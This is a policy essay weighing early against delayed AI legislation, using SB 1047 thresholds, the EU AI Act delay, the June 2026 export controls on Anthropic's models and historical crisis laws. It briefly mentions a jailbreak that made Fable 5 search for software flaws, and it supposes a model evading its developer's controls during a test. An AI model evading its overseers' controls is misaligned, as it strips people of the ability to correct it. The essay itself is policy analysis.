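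The machines never caught on. In 1998 the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, because the player lacked the Act's copying controls. The federal appeals court ruled in *Recording Industry Ass'n of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems* (1999) that the Act did not apply. Its definition of a digital musical recording excluded anything stored on an object that also held computer programs, and the Rio took its music from computer hard drives. The court accepted that this reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act", since any manufacturer could escape it by passing music through a computer. *I'm in Love with My Car*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, describes a later ruling that reached the same conclusion about hard drives in cars.

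Winter and Bullock contrast the Act with the hands-off American approach to the early internet, which they think has aged better. The comparison is fair for tape recorders. Congress wrote elaborate rules for a product that hardly anyone owned, and it would have had reason not to if it had waited for a few years of sales figures. The exception for computers is a different kind of mistake, because computers were already common in 1992. A more flexible definition might have brought the Rio and later the iPod under the Act, though listeners might not have welcomed a royalty on every player.

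The Act failed mostly by covering too little, so it did not hold back the MP3 player. But a rule that covers too little can still be worse than no rule. In the base example, a rule that prevents no harm leads to a total loss of 30 (10 from the rule and 20 from the harm), compared with 20 for never acting.

### Cost and compute thresholds

The final version of SB 1047 covered a new model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. In December 2024, three months after Newsom's veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which rivalled leading American models on many tests. DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of training at about $5.6 million, or one-eighteenth of the bill's threshold.

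That figure is DeepSeek's estimate of the cost of renting the chips for the final training run, at $2 an hour per chip. It leaves out salaries, earlier research and failed experiments, so it greatly understates the full cost of developing V3 from scratch. But it is roughly comparable to the threshold in SB 1047, which also counted only the computing used in training.

V3 shows how quickly a cost threshold can become outdated. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), an article on the lessons of industrial regulation, records the criticism that models were increasingly likely to be exempt because fewer would cost $100 million. But V3 does not show that the bill would have exempted a dangerous model while covering its rivals, since the leading American models of 2024 probably also fell short of 10²⁶ operations.

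Ball, in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, had explained the weakness in the spring of 2024. American law regulates banks partly by their size, and banks generally want to grow, whereas AI developers already try to use less computing because it is an expense, and a threshold gives them another reason to. If legislators leave the threshold unchanged, cheaper chips will eventually bring much of the industry above it. If they keep raising it to match the frontier, smaller developers will reach the same capabilities below it. The $100 million condition in SB 1047 eased the first problem by exempting models that had become cheap to train, but it worsened the second.

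Reasoning models added another difficulty, because part of their ability comes from computing done after training, which neither threshold counted. Ball says the bill's compute threshold was out of date before Newsom vetoed it. A state agency could have reset the number of operations from 2027, so he overstates when he says the bill would have fixed the threshold in statute. The $100 million cost threshold, though, would have changed only with inflation.

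Ignorance only partly explains the bad fit. An early version of SB 1047 also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as those above the compute threshold. That clause would have been a better way to catch efficient models, but legislators removed it. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* treats the removal as a case of politics weakening the bill, and a later legislature would face the same pressures.

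In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) defend a more modest use of thresholds. They think a threshold should not be an end in itself and should come with a way to update it. A regulator could use one to decide which models to examine more closely, and then test what those models can do.

Ball would rather regulate companies than models. According to Wiblin, Ball suggests selecting them by their spending on research and development, which firms record carefully because it is tax-deductible. That measure would include the cost of experiments, which DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure left out. But it is still a proxy, and would miss a small firm that adapted someone else's published model for a dangerous purpose.

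### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, as the European Commission proposed it in 2021, regulated AI systems according to their use. Screening job applicants, for example, counted as high-risk, while most other uses carried few duties or none. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, has no single use. The European Parliament and the member states then added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a guide by the Parliament's research service. Leicht points out that the technology soon changed again, with reasoning models and frequent small updates, and that officials had to adjust the new rules through the Code of Practice.

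The late addition left parts of the Act that fit together poorly. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the drafters wrote the definition of a "serious incident" for AI systems and never adapted it for models, though the rules for models rely on it. The definition covers events such as deaths, serious damage to property and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. If a model evaded its developer's controls during a test but did no serious damage, the company might not have to report it, even though regulators would very much want to know.

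The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the delay in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), and the European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July, six days before most of those duties were due to begin. Duties for uses listed as high-risk, such as hiring, were delayed by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products that already need safety checks were delayed by a year, to 2 August 2028.

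The regulation gives two main reasons for moving the date. The technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the duties. Keeping the old date would have risked a large rise in companies' costs. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first harmonised standard only in October 2026.

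The EU's official reasons for the delay concern readiness, not its choice of which systems to regulate. Ball sees a deeper fault in how legislators passed a very long law telling companies to do a good job with AI and left everyone else to work out what that meant. He says much the same of Colorado's law, parts of which followed the European model. The late standards partly support him, because a duty that nobody can yet explain was probably enacted too soon. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay postponed this problem without solving it.

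However, the 2026 regulation corrected some of the Act's mistakes within two years of the Act's publication. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, which could have classified too many products as high-risk. It also filled a gap by banning AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, citing the spread of such systems since the Act passed.

### When a flawed rule is still worth having

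In the base example, a rule that prevents 80% of the harm has an expected cost of 14 only because nobody can amend it. If the government finds the flaw in the first period and fixes it at no extra cost, the rule lets through 4 of that period's 20 units of harm and none afterwards. This lowers its expected cost to 10.8, close to that of a sound rule.

Having no rule also creates path dependence. A reader who commented on *How I Approach AI Policy* asked whether caution might also lock in a harmful path, especially since Ball expects AI politics to grow coarser. The European delay is an example, because it gave companies another 16 months to bring high-risk systems to market before the duties on those systems begin. A system already on the market by then is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Software that a company sells to private employers in November 2027 can therefore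 stay outside the rules until the company makes such a change.

How much this matters depends on the chance that a legislature could still pass a sound rule after waiting. The table assumes that it is certain to learn the truth:

| Early rule | Expected cost of acting now | Chance of passing a later rule above which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents all the harm | 10 | 71% |
| Prevents 80%, amended after the first period | 10.8 | 66% |
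| Prevents 80%, never amended | 14 | 43% |
| Prevents 50%, never amended | 20 | 0% |

Accepting a fairly poor rule today therefore makes sense for someone who expects Congress to be deadlocked for years, but someone who trusts it to act on good evidence should wait for a better one. At 50% and with no prospect of amendment, the early rule is worth no more than never acting, so any chance of a later law makes waiting better.

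Wiblin also put it to Ball in their interview that the technology will keep changing, so the picture will never be clear, and that a legislature that starts early can watch how its rules work and improve them each year. This depends on legislators returning to the subject. The EU did, though under pressure from a deadline it was about to miss.

A poor threshold also does much less damage in some laws than in others. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations that Ball criticised in SB 1047. If it is too low, some developers of harmless models will have to write unnecessary reports. If it is too high, the state will lack information about a model it should have known about. In a law that forbids the release of any covered model without a licence, a threshold that is too low could keep a useful product off the market for months, and one that is too high would let a dangerous model go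 on sale without any check.

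## Late action and blunt emergency measures

A government with no licensing law can still take an AI model off the market. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department did so with export rules, and two of the most capable models then available went offline for 18 days. People who want early legislation cite the episode as an example of the harm waiting can do. They argue that when something goes wrong, a government without suitable rules will use whatever rules it has, and will probably impose a blunt measure, meaning a restriction that covers far more than the problem that prompted it.

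Officials sometimes want a sweeping restriction even though a narrower one is available. In those cases, an earlier law might have changed little, and it would be wrong to blame the restriction's damage on waiting.

### How delay leads to bluntness

Delay can lead to blunt emergency measures only after an incident, when officials have very little time to respond. An American agency normally publishes a draft regulation and answers comments on it, which can easily take a year, but after a frightening report political leaders want an answer within days. Officials also know little about the danger, and much of what they do know comes from the company concerned or its competitors. If Congress has never passed a law on the subject, nobody has clear authority to order a specific fix, so government lawyers search older statutes for a power that takes effect at once. Congress wrote that power for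 a different problem, and its limits are unlikely to fit the new one.

Uncertainty also pushes officials to use whatever power they find as broadly as they can. They will get the blame if an attacker exploits a gap they left, whereas thousands of harmless users who lose a service can do little to them.

Bluntness makes a late rule more expensive. In the base example, waiting loses its advantage once the late rule costs 30 instead of 10, because the expected cost of waiting is then 0.2 × (20 + 30) = 10, the same as acting early. If there is only an even chance that the late rule will be this blunt, the expected cost of waiting is 8, and waiting is still the better choice.

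These figures assume that the government acts only if the technology really is harmful. In a hurry, it may also act on a false alarm. The table gives the expected cost of waiting, which a government should compare with the 10 it would pay to act now:

| Chance of restricting a harmless technology by mistake | Late rule costs 10 | Late rule costs 20 | Late rule costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 8 | 10 |
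| 25% | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| 50% | 10 | 16 | 22 |

False alarms therefore weaken the case for waiting more than bluntness alone does. But they do much less damage if the government corrects them quickly. If it lifts a mistaken rule soon enough to recover 90% of a 30-point loss, a 25% chance of a false alarm raises the loss from waiting only from 10 to 10.6 points.

A government can also prepare while it waits. Suppose drafting a narrow rule in advance costs 1 point, and adopting it costs the usual 10 if it is needed. Leaving false alarms aside, waiting then costs 7, which is better than either acting now or waiting unprepared. Officials might ignore the draft in a crisis, but preparing it is still worthwhile if the chance that they use it is above 25%.

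### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic's first Mythos model had alarmed officials with its ability to find software flaws. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, with the help of classified tests of their hacking ability. The order specified that none of this authorized compulsory licensing.

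The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order did not define a covered frontier model and that agencies had to pay for the work out of existing budgets. It added that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers stayed out.

Anthropic released its next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June, a week into the 60 days. The two share the same underlying model. Fable, which was released to the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer, and only a small group of vetted organisations could use it, for defensive work.

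Officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new order, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. But the framework meant to govern such a test did not yet exist. Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026) reported that officials later complained Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order, and that the company replied it had the government's explicit approval to release Fable. Both claims could be true, because Anthropic had dealt with several agencies and no law specified whose approval counted.

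### The export controls of June 2026

On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. On Friday officials and Anthropic's executives held a series of tense calls. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

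At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any "foreign person", wherever located, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and faced criminal and civil penalties for not complying. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, quotes the wording. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

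The restriction was far wider than the reported problem, which was a jailbreak that made Fable look for software flaws. A teacher in Norway or Ohio could no longer use Fable to plan a lesson. Organisations using Mythos 5 to defend their own systems lost access to it too, although the jailbreak concerned Fable's safeguards.

Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had seen evidence only of a narrow jailbreak, which revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It believed no developer could make a model impossible to jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It added that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical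 facts".

The administration gave a very different account. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" and told Fox Business that the company had not taken seriously the request to fix the problem. Another told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused either to repair the model or to withdraw it. People close to the company denied that it had refused to fix anything.

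The published evidence on the technical question mostly favours Anthropic, though Anthropic published most of it. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. Officials believed the jailbreak unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, but they never published evidence that would let outsiders check this.

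On 26 June, Commerce let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests.

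### A borrowed power

Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, export lawyers' term for a notice that one company now needs a licence. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Unlike an exported chip, however, Fable stays on a server and sends back answers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One concerns military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China. Lutnick said he feared that such users would obtain the models, but his letter covered every foreign national, and he did not explain which military uses the models would serve. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies. According to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign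 military intelligence*, an export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this provision before. Neither provision settles whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, and the essay considers that interpretation a stretch.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was somewhat more favorable to the government and thought its legal theory plausible on its face. But he noted that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to the remote use of American technology. Members would have had little reason to pass it if they thought existing law already covered such use.

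A year earlier, in May 2025, the Trump administration had removed a better-fitting tool by rescinding a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the list of controlled items. The rule would not have covered ordinary users, who never receive the weights, but it would at least have given officials a category written for AI models. Some of what appears to result from waiting therefore resulted from the rule's repeal.

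### What caused the bluntness

Anthropic's critics and defenders disagree about whether, during a few hours of telephone calls, the company refused a reasonable request for a repair or was willing to fix the problem. The answer affects how much to blame the lack of a law. If Anthropic refused, officials tried the narrow remedy first and failed because they had no clear power to insist on it. A statute that let them order a repair, or suspend only the hacking-related functions, would probably have led to a smaller restriction. If Anthropic was willing, officials went straight to the widest measure they had, and a statute would have helped only if it had required them to try something narrower first.

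Even under the power officials borrowed, Lutnick could have limited the letter to the countries named in the military-intelligence rule. Anthropic might still have struggled to identify every user from those countries, but it could have blocked connections from there and kept serving everyone else. If officials did ask the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes, they wanted the model offline, and a narrower letter would not have achieved that.

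The officials behind the June order may also have had other motives. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it as a "supply chain risk". According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities, and the Defense Secretary celebrated the order. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the order. Some officials also had another reason to distrust Anthropic. About two weeks before the order, they had threatened the company with export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic withdrew that access, though a source close to the company said it had not needed the threat to do so.

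OpenAI's experience that month gives a partial comparison. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of launching it openly as planned. The public got the model on 9 July. This restriction was much milder than the one on Anthropic, under the same law, which suggests that a company's cooperation affects the outcome. But OpenAI had not yet released its model, so there was nothing to recall, and it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls worked as a threat to every later developer, so the scheme was voluntary in name only.

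The order probably depended on the lack of a statute, but that lack does not by itself explain why the order was so broad. Its clearest effect was that officials did not have to publish reasons, give notice or hear an appeal before a product used by a very large number of people became unavailable. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, who had argued against ambitious early laws, complaining that the government was willing to "arbitrarily and abruptly remove America's best models from all foreign use". His case for waiting has to allow for this risk, since the executive can still act while the legislature waits.

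The quick reversal shows one advantage of emergency powers, which is that a minister can both impose and lift a restriction by letter. Legislatures rarely repeal a statute within three weeks of finding it too broad. Most of the direct harm stopped on 1 July, when customers regained access to the models. The reversal also suggests that the first order was broader than necessary, because the government accepted a filter and some promises in its place. But Anthropic may have built the filter so quickly only because its best product was offline.

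The controls had lasting effects. Anthropic's promises cover future models, and Lutnick can bring the restrictions back without a vote. After June, any developer with a new frontier model had good reason to ask Washington before releasing it. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the directive as the preclearance regime that the executive order had disclaimed, with even less process.

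### The framework due in August

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. Three days later, officials went through a draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House did not intend to publish it.

Outsiders know about the framework only from leaks. It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). It excludes open models, although nobody can recall them after release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that companies are supposed to submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch, and that smaller laboratories worry the largest firms are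 shaping the rules to suit themselves. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) found that in September people in the industry still did not know how to approach the government or who would examine their models.

At the end of that month six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed further voluntary commitments on audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took this to mean that the country would stick with self-regulation. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that the framework was still secret on 6 October, when Democrats were pressing for answers. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration also refused to give key documents to the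 Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement reached in September.

The secrecy weakens the argument for using a voluntary scheme to learn before legislating, because officials may learn a great deal that legislators never see, as with California's confidential incident reports. Smaller companies also cannot prepare for standards they have not seen.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

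Italy already had a suitable statute in 2023, but enforcing it still left the country without ChatGPT for about four weeks. On 31 March the data protection authority announced an order that stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. It cited a recent data leak, the lack of age checks, and doubts about the legal basis for training on personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In April the authority published a list of the changes it wanted, and the service returned on 28 April.

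The order fell within the subject of European data protection law, although that law was not written for chatbots. The restriction was still broad, since adults who had no complaint lost the service along with children. The Italians did get published reasons and a public list of conditions, neither of which the Commerce Department ever gave Anthropic's customers. A statute seems to be more reliable at making regulators explain a restriction than at keeping the restriction narrow.

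### Three American crisis laws

The USA PATRIOT Act is the usual example of a bad law passed in a hurry. President Bush signed it on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The Senate had passed it by 98 votes to 1. One section allowed investigators to search a home and tell the owner only later, and it applied to federal crimes in general, not just terrorism. In the year to September 2010, about three-quarters of the requests for warrants for these searches concerned drugs, and fewer than one in a hundred concerned terrorism. Congress had set expiry dates for several of the Act's surveillance powers, but not for this one.

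Another section let the FBI obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 the government relied on it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the section had never authorised this, and Congress ended the programme a few weeks later.

Lack of preparation does not explain these results very well. The Justice Department was able to send Congress a draft about a week after the attacks because it had wanted many of these powers for years. Congress had rejected versions of several of them in the 1990s. A finished draft reflects the aims of the people who wrote it, so it is not necessarily narrow, and a crisis may remove the opposition that had kept those aims in check.

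Roberta Romano made a similar charge against the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on company accounts after the energy company Enron collapsed. The Senate's bill was moving slowly until June 2002, when the telephone company WorldCom admitted to billions of dollars of false accounting. The bill became law five weeks later. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, Romano (2005) argued that Congress, in an election year with a falling stock market, had adopted reforms that had little to do with the Enron scandal and that their supporters had been promoting long before it.

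She tested this against existing research on four of the Act's requirements. One bars auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. By her count, 19 of 25 studies suggested that the ban addressed a problem that did not exist. She concluded that such requirements should be optional.

Prentice and Spence (2007) answered her in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance*. They read the evidence as more favourable to the Act than she did, and disputed that Congress had acted without thinking. The Senate Banking Committee had held ten hearings before WorldCom's admission. The Senate, at least, had deliberated, which makes the Act a doubtful example of legislation by panic. Reforms may also have a long history because people noticed a real weakness early.

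The Act's costs did surprise its regulators. The Securities and Exchange Commission expected the new reports on internal controls to cost each company about $91,000 a year, while a survey of mostly large companies put the average first-year cost at over $4 million. The difference in the companies covered cannot explain most of the gap. Regulators simplified the audits in 2007, and in 2010 Congress exempted the smallest companies from the most expensive part. In *SOX after Ten Years*, Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 papers and found that costs had fallen and financial reporting appeared to have improved, though nobody had shown that the Act was the cause. They considered it unproven whether the Act had made society better or worse off overall.

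The drug law of 1938 has a much better reputation. In the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee company sold a liquid antibiotic dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, and more than 100 people died. The law did not require the company to test the product for safety. But the company had called the medicine an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, when it contained none. The Food and Drug Administration used this labelling offence to seize the remaining bottles, and its inspectors tracked down nearly all of the medicine.

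This was as clear a case of a borrowed power as the export letter to Anthropic, but its effect was narrow because a mislabelling charge applies to one product. If the company had called the medicine a "solution", the agency would have had no legal ground to seize it. Borrowed powers therefore make the response arbitrary, since it may be far too wide or far too weak depending on what an earlier legislature happened to write.

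By then a bill to replace the old law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. Congress passed it after the deaths, and President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938. People often cite this as proof that reformers should keep a bill ready, although the law's best-known requirement, that companies show a new drug is safe before selling it, was not in the 1933 draft. Legislators added that clause after the disaster, and they didn't have to write everything else at the same time because the years of work had given them definitions, enforcement powers and committed supporters.

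The clause was also modest. A company could sell a drug if the agency did not object within 60 days, and it did not have to prove that the drug worked. Congress again had a stalled bill available when it began requiring proof that drugs worked in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe.

### Which crises people remember

These cases do not show how often crises lead to bad laws, because writers choose the PATRIOT Act to warn against panic and the drug law to argue for drafting bills in advance. They rarely mention crises that led to no legislation. In 2017, for example, hackers took personal data on about 147 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax, and Congress passed no general privacy law in response.

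Selective memory can make crisis laws look much worse than they are. Suppose half of all crisis laws turn out badly, and people keep citing every bad one but only one in five of the good ones, because a law that works soon looks ordinary. Then 83% of the cited examples will be bad.

A proper test would compare laws passed after a crisis with laws passed in calm conditions on similar subjects. The Audio Home Recording Act, for example, was passed in calm conditions and still failed to cover the MP3 player. The test would also have to count emergency orders that officials imposed and soon withdrew, which leave less of a record than statutes. Frontier AI has so far had only one recall under export law, and it involved a company that was already fighting the government in court.

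### Late laws and executive power

Anton Leicht thinks the main danger of a late law is that it strengthens the executive. In 2024, he doubted that advocates should push for binding rules. In *Locked Down*, written just after the White House decided in August 2026 to keep its framework private, he wants Congress to pass something soon, even if waiting longer would produce a better bill.

He expects control over AI to pass to security agencies in small steps. Developers already do what officials ask, partly because they fear something worse, so nobody tests whether the officials have the legal power to require it. Once the National Security Agency sees every important model a month before release, it can delay a model without forbidding it, by returning a call on Monday instead of Friday or taking longer over its tests. Each new restriction starts out too broad, officials soften it after protests,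 and part of it stays in place. As more information becomes classified, the agencies can say that only they understand the problem.

A legislature that acts late finds an arrangement already in place and has little independent knowledge to draw on in changing it. Leicht mentions the PATRIOT Act as a case in which Congress hurriedly gave the executive more power. He adds that the midterm elections and the start of a new Congress would take up months in which power could concentrate further.

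The events between June and October fit this account fairly well. The controls on Fable ended, but the promises about future models remained, and the framework stayed secret. His historical evidence is weaker. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave new powers to an independent commission and a new board that inspects auditors, neither of which takes daily orders from the president. In 1978, after revelations about illegal surveillance, Congress reduced executive power by making the government ask a special court for warrants. The direction seems to depend on whom the public blames. Legislators tend to give officials more power after an attack by outsiders but may take some away after an abuse by officials, and the next AI crisis could be of either kind.

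Early legislation can restrain a president. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman, who had seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Several justices gave weight to Congress's decision five years earlier not to grant such a power. An AI statute would need to be just as clear about the powers it withholds. If Congress created a careful review process for frontier models but left export law unchanged, a future Commerce Secretary could still send the same letter.

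## Public attention and the chance to pass expert-designed policy

A statute that created a review process for frontier models and also stopped officials from using export law for the same purpose would need precise drafting. Some people who work on AI policy think specialists can draft such laws well only while the subject gets little public attention. If so, a government that waits may learn more and still pass a worse law, because specialists will no longer control the drafting.

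### Kingdon's policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of when laws become possible in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy in the late 1970s to describe three largely independent "streams". In the first, people come to see a condition as a problem, often after a disaster. In the second, specialists develop proposals and argue over them for years. In the third, elections and shifts in the national mood change what politicians are willing to do.

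A policy window is a period in which political conditions make a law possible. It opens when the streams meet. Some windows are predictable, such as the months after an election, while others follow an accident. Windows tend to close quickly because officials think they have dealt with the problem, try to and fail, or move to other jobs. Advocates who already have a proposal therefore look for a problem to attach it to. The 1938 drug law, a long-stalled bill that passed after a mass poisoning, fits this account well.

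Kingdon also found that presidents, leading members of Congress and the media mostly determine which subjects the government takes up, while academics, civil servants and congressional staff mostly determine which proposals it considers. If he is right, public attention and expert drafting can work together. Anyone who wants to keep AI policy out of public view has to show that attention affects the content of a law as well as its timing.

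### The argument for acting quietly

Salience is how much attention the public and politicians pay to an issue. Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that high salience makes AI policy volatile and imprecise. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The salience of AI is rising.
2. Once some aspect of AI is highly salient, politicians with broader causes take it over from the specialists.
3. The resulting policy follows the public mood on those causes, so it fits the evidence about AI less well.
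4. For some measures, a poor fit makes the policy useless or harmful.
5. Specialists should therefore settle those measures before the attention arrives.

He applies the conclusion only to measures that need precision, such as frontier safety rules and international treaties. For large-scale redistribution in response to job losses, which could never pass without public pressure, he advises preparing good versions of popular ideas. He also thinks public attention is effective at blocking policies. The people who defeated the moratorium on state AI laws ranged from Nashville artists to people who warned of AI catastrophe on Steve Bannon's *War Room* show, and they did not have to agree on what should replace it.

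### Whether attention is rising

The polling organisation AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The Associated Press's story on the poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

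These figures measure opinion, which differs from salience. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and never think about it when voting. Politicians' actions are better evidence of salience. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and the National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 measures adopted across 38 states that year. By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Data centres had also become prominent in major midterm races.

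AI still tends to rank low when pollsters ask people to choose the most important issues. Leicht answers that concern about AI will appear as concern about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. He may be right, but this makes the first premise hard to test, since almost any rise in economic anxiety could count as evidence for it.

Public attention can also fall. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public alarm over a problem usually fades once people see what a solution would require. If AI follows that pattern, specialists who miss one quiet period may get another, though new models and accidents keep drawing public attention back to AI.

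### Who decides when nobody is watching

Some evidence supports the second premise. Leicht points out that Senator Bernie Sanders, who has spent his career opposing corporate power, began advocating a pause on AI, and that Senator Josh Hawley, a critic of large technology companies, began criticizing AI laboratories. Each fitted AI into a cause he already had. President Trump did something similar in September 2026, when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, as Roll Call reported.

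But when the public pays little attention to an issue, the people in charge may not be neutral specialists. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. He found that company managers usually got the rules they wanted while public attention was low, because legislators deferred to their expertise and few others followed the details. Managers lost much of that advantage when the public paid more attention.

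The White House's secret testing framework was probably the important American AI policy that received the least public attention in 2026. Smaller laboratories worried about the largest firms' influence on it, as Culpepper's findings would suggest. Leicht replies that AI differs from older fights with industry because supporters of regulation have money, good ideas and access to policymakers. Those advantages help only when these supporters are included in the policy discussions.

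The public also does not yet clearly favor either party on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Compromise should therefore be easier to reach than on an issue where voters have already taken sides.

### Whether attention makes policy worse

Data centres are a useful test of the third premise because many people notice them. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, banned new ones for a year after residents objected to a proposed project, and other local governments have adopted similar pauses. Residents were mostly worried about water, electricity and noise. The ban addressed those concerns and was easy to reverse, though such measures don't limit what an AI model can do.

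Restricting data centres is a worse fit when the aim is to control AI itself. Sanders called in December 2025 for a national moratorium on new data centres. Developers could respond by building abroad or by using their existing computers more efficiently. Leicht calls a bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez "an ineffective version of an ill-advised idea".

Experts who focus on one part of a problem can also produce restrictions as broad as any that voters demand. Singapore stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022, and Ireland's grid operator in effect stopped connecting new ones around Dublin. In both countries, the pressure came mainly from officials worried about energy supply.

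Public attention sometimes improves a law. Few voters were following the EU's AI Act when the European Commission proposed it in 2021. After ChatGPT drew public interest, legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models. The chapter fitted poorly with the rest of the Act, but without that interest they might not have added it.

A worse law may still be worth more than a better one that has little chance of passing. Suppose, in the base example, that specialists have a 20% chance of quietly passing a sound rule today. The rule costs 10 and never acting costs 20, so the attempt is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. Suppose that public alarm one period later would create a 60% chance of passing a rule, but one that prevents only 80% of the remaining harm. The value of that later chance depends on what sets off the alarm:

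| Attempt | Chance of passing | Expected saving over never acting |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet, now, with a sound rule | 20% | 2 |
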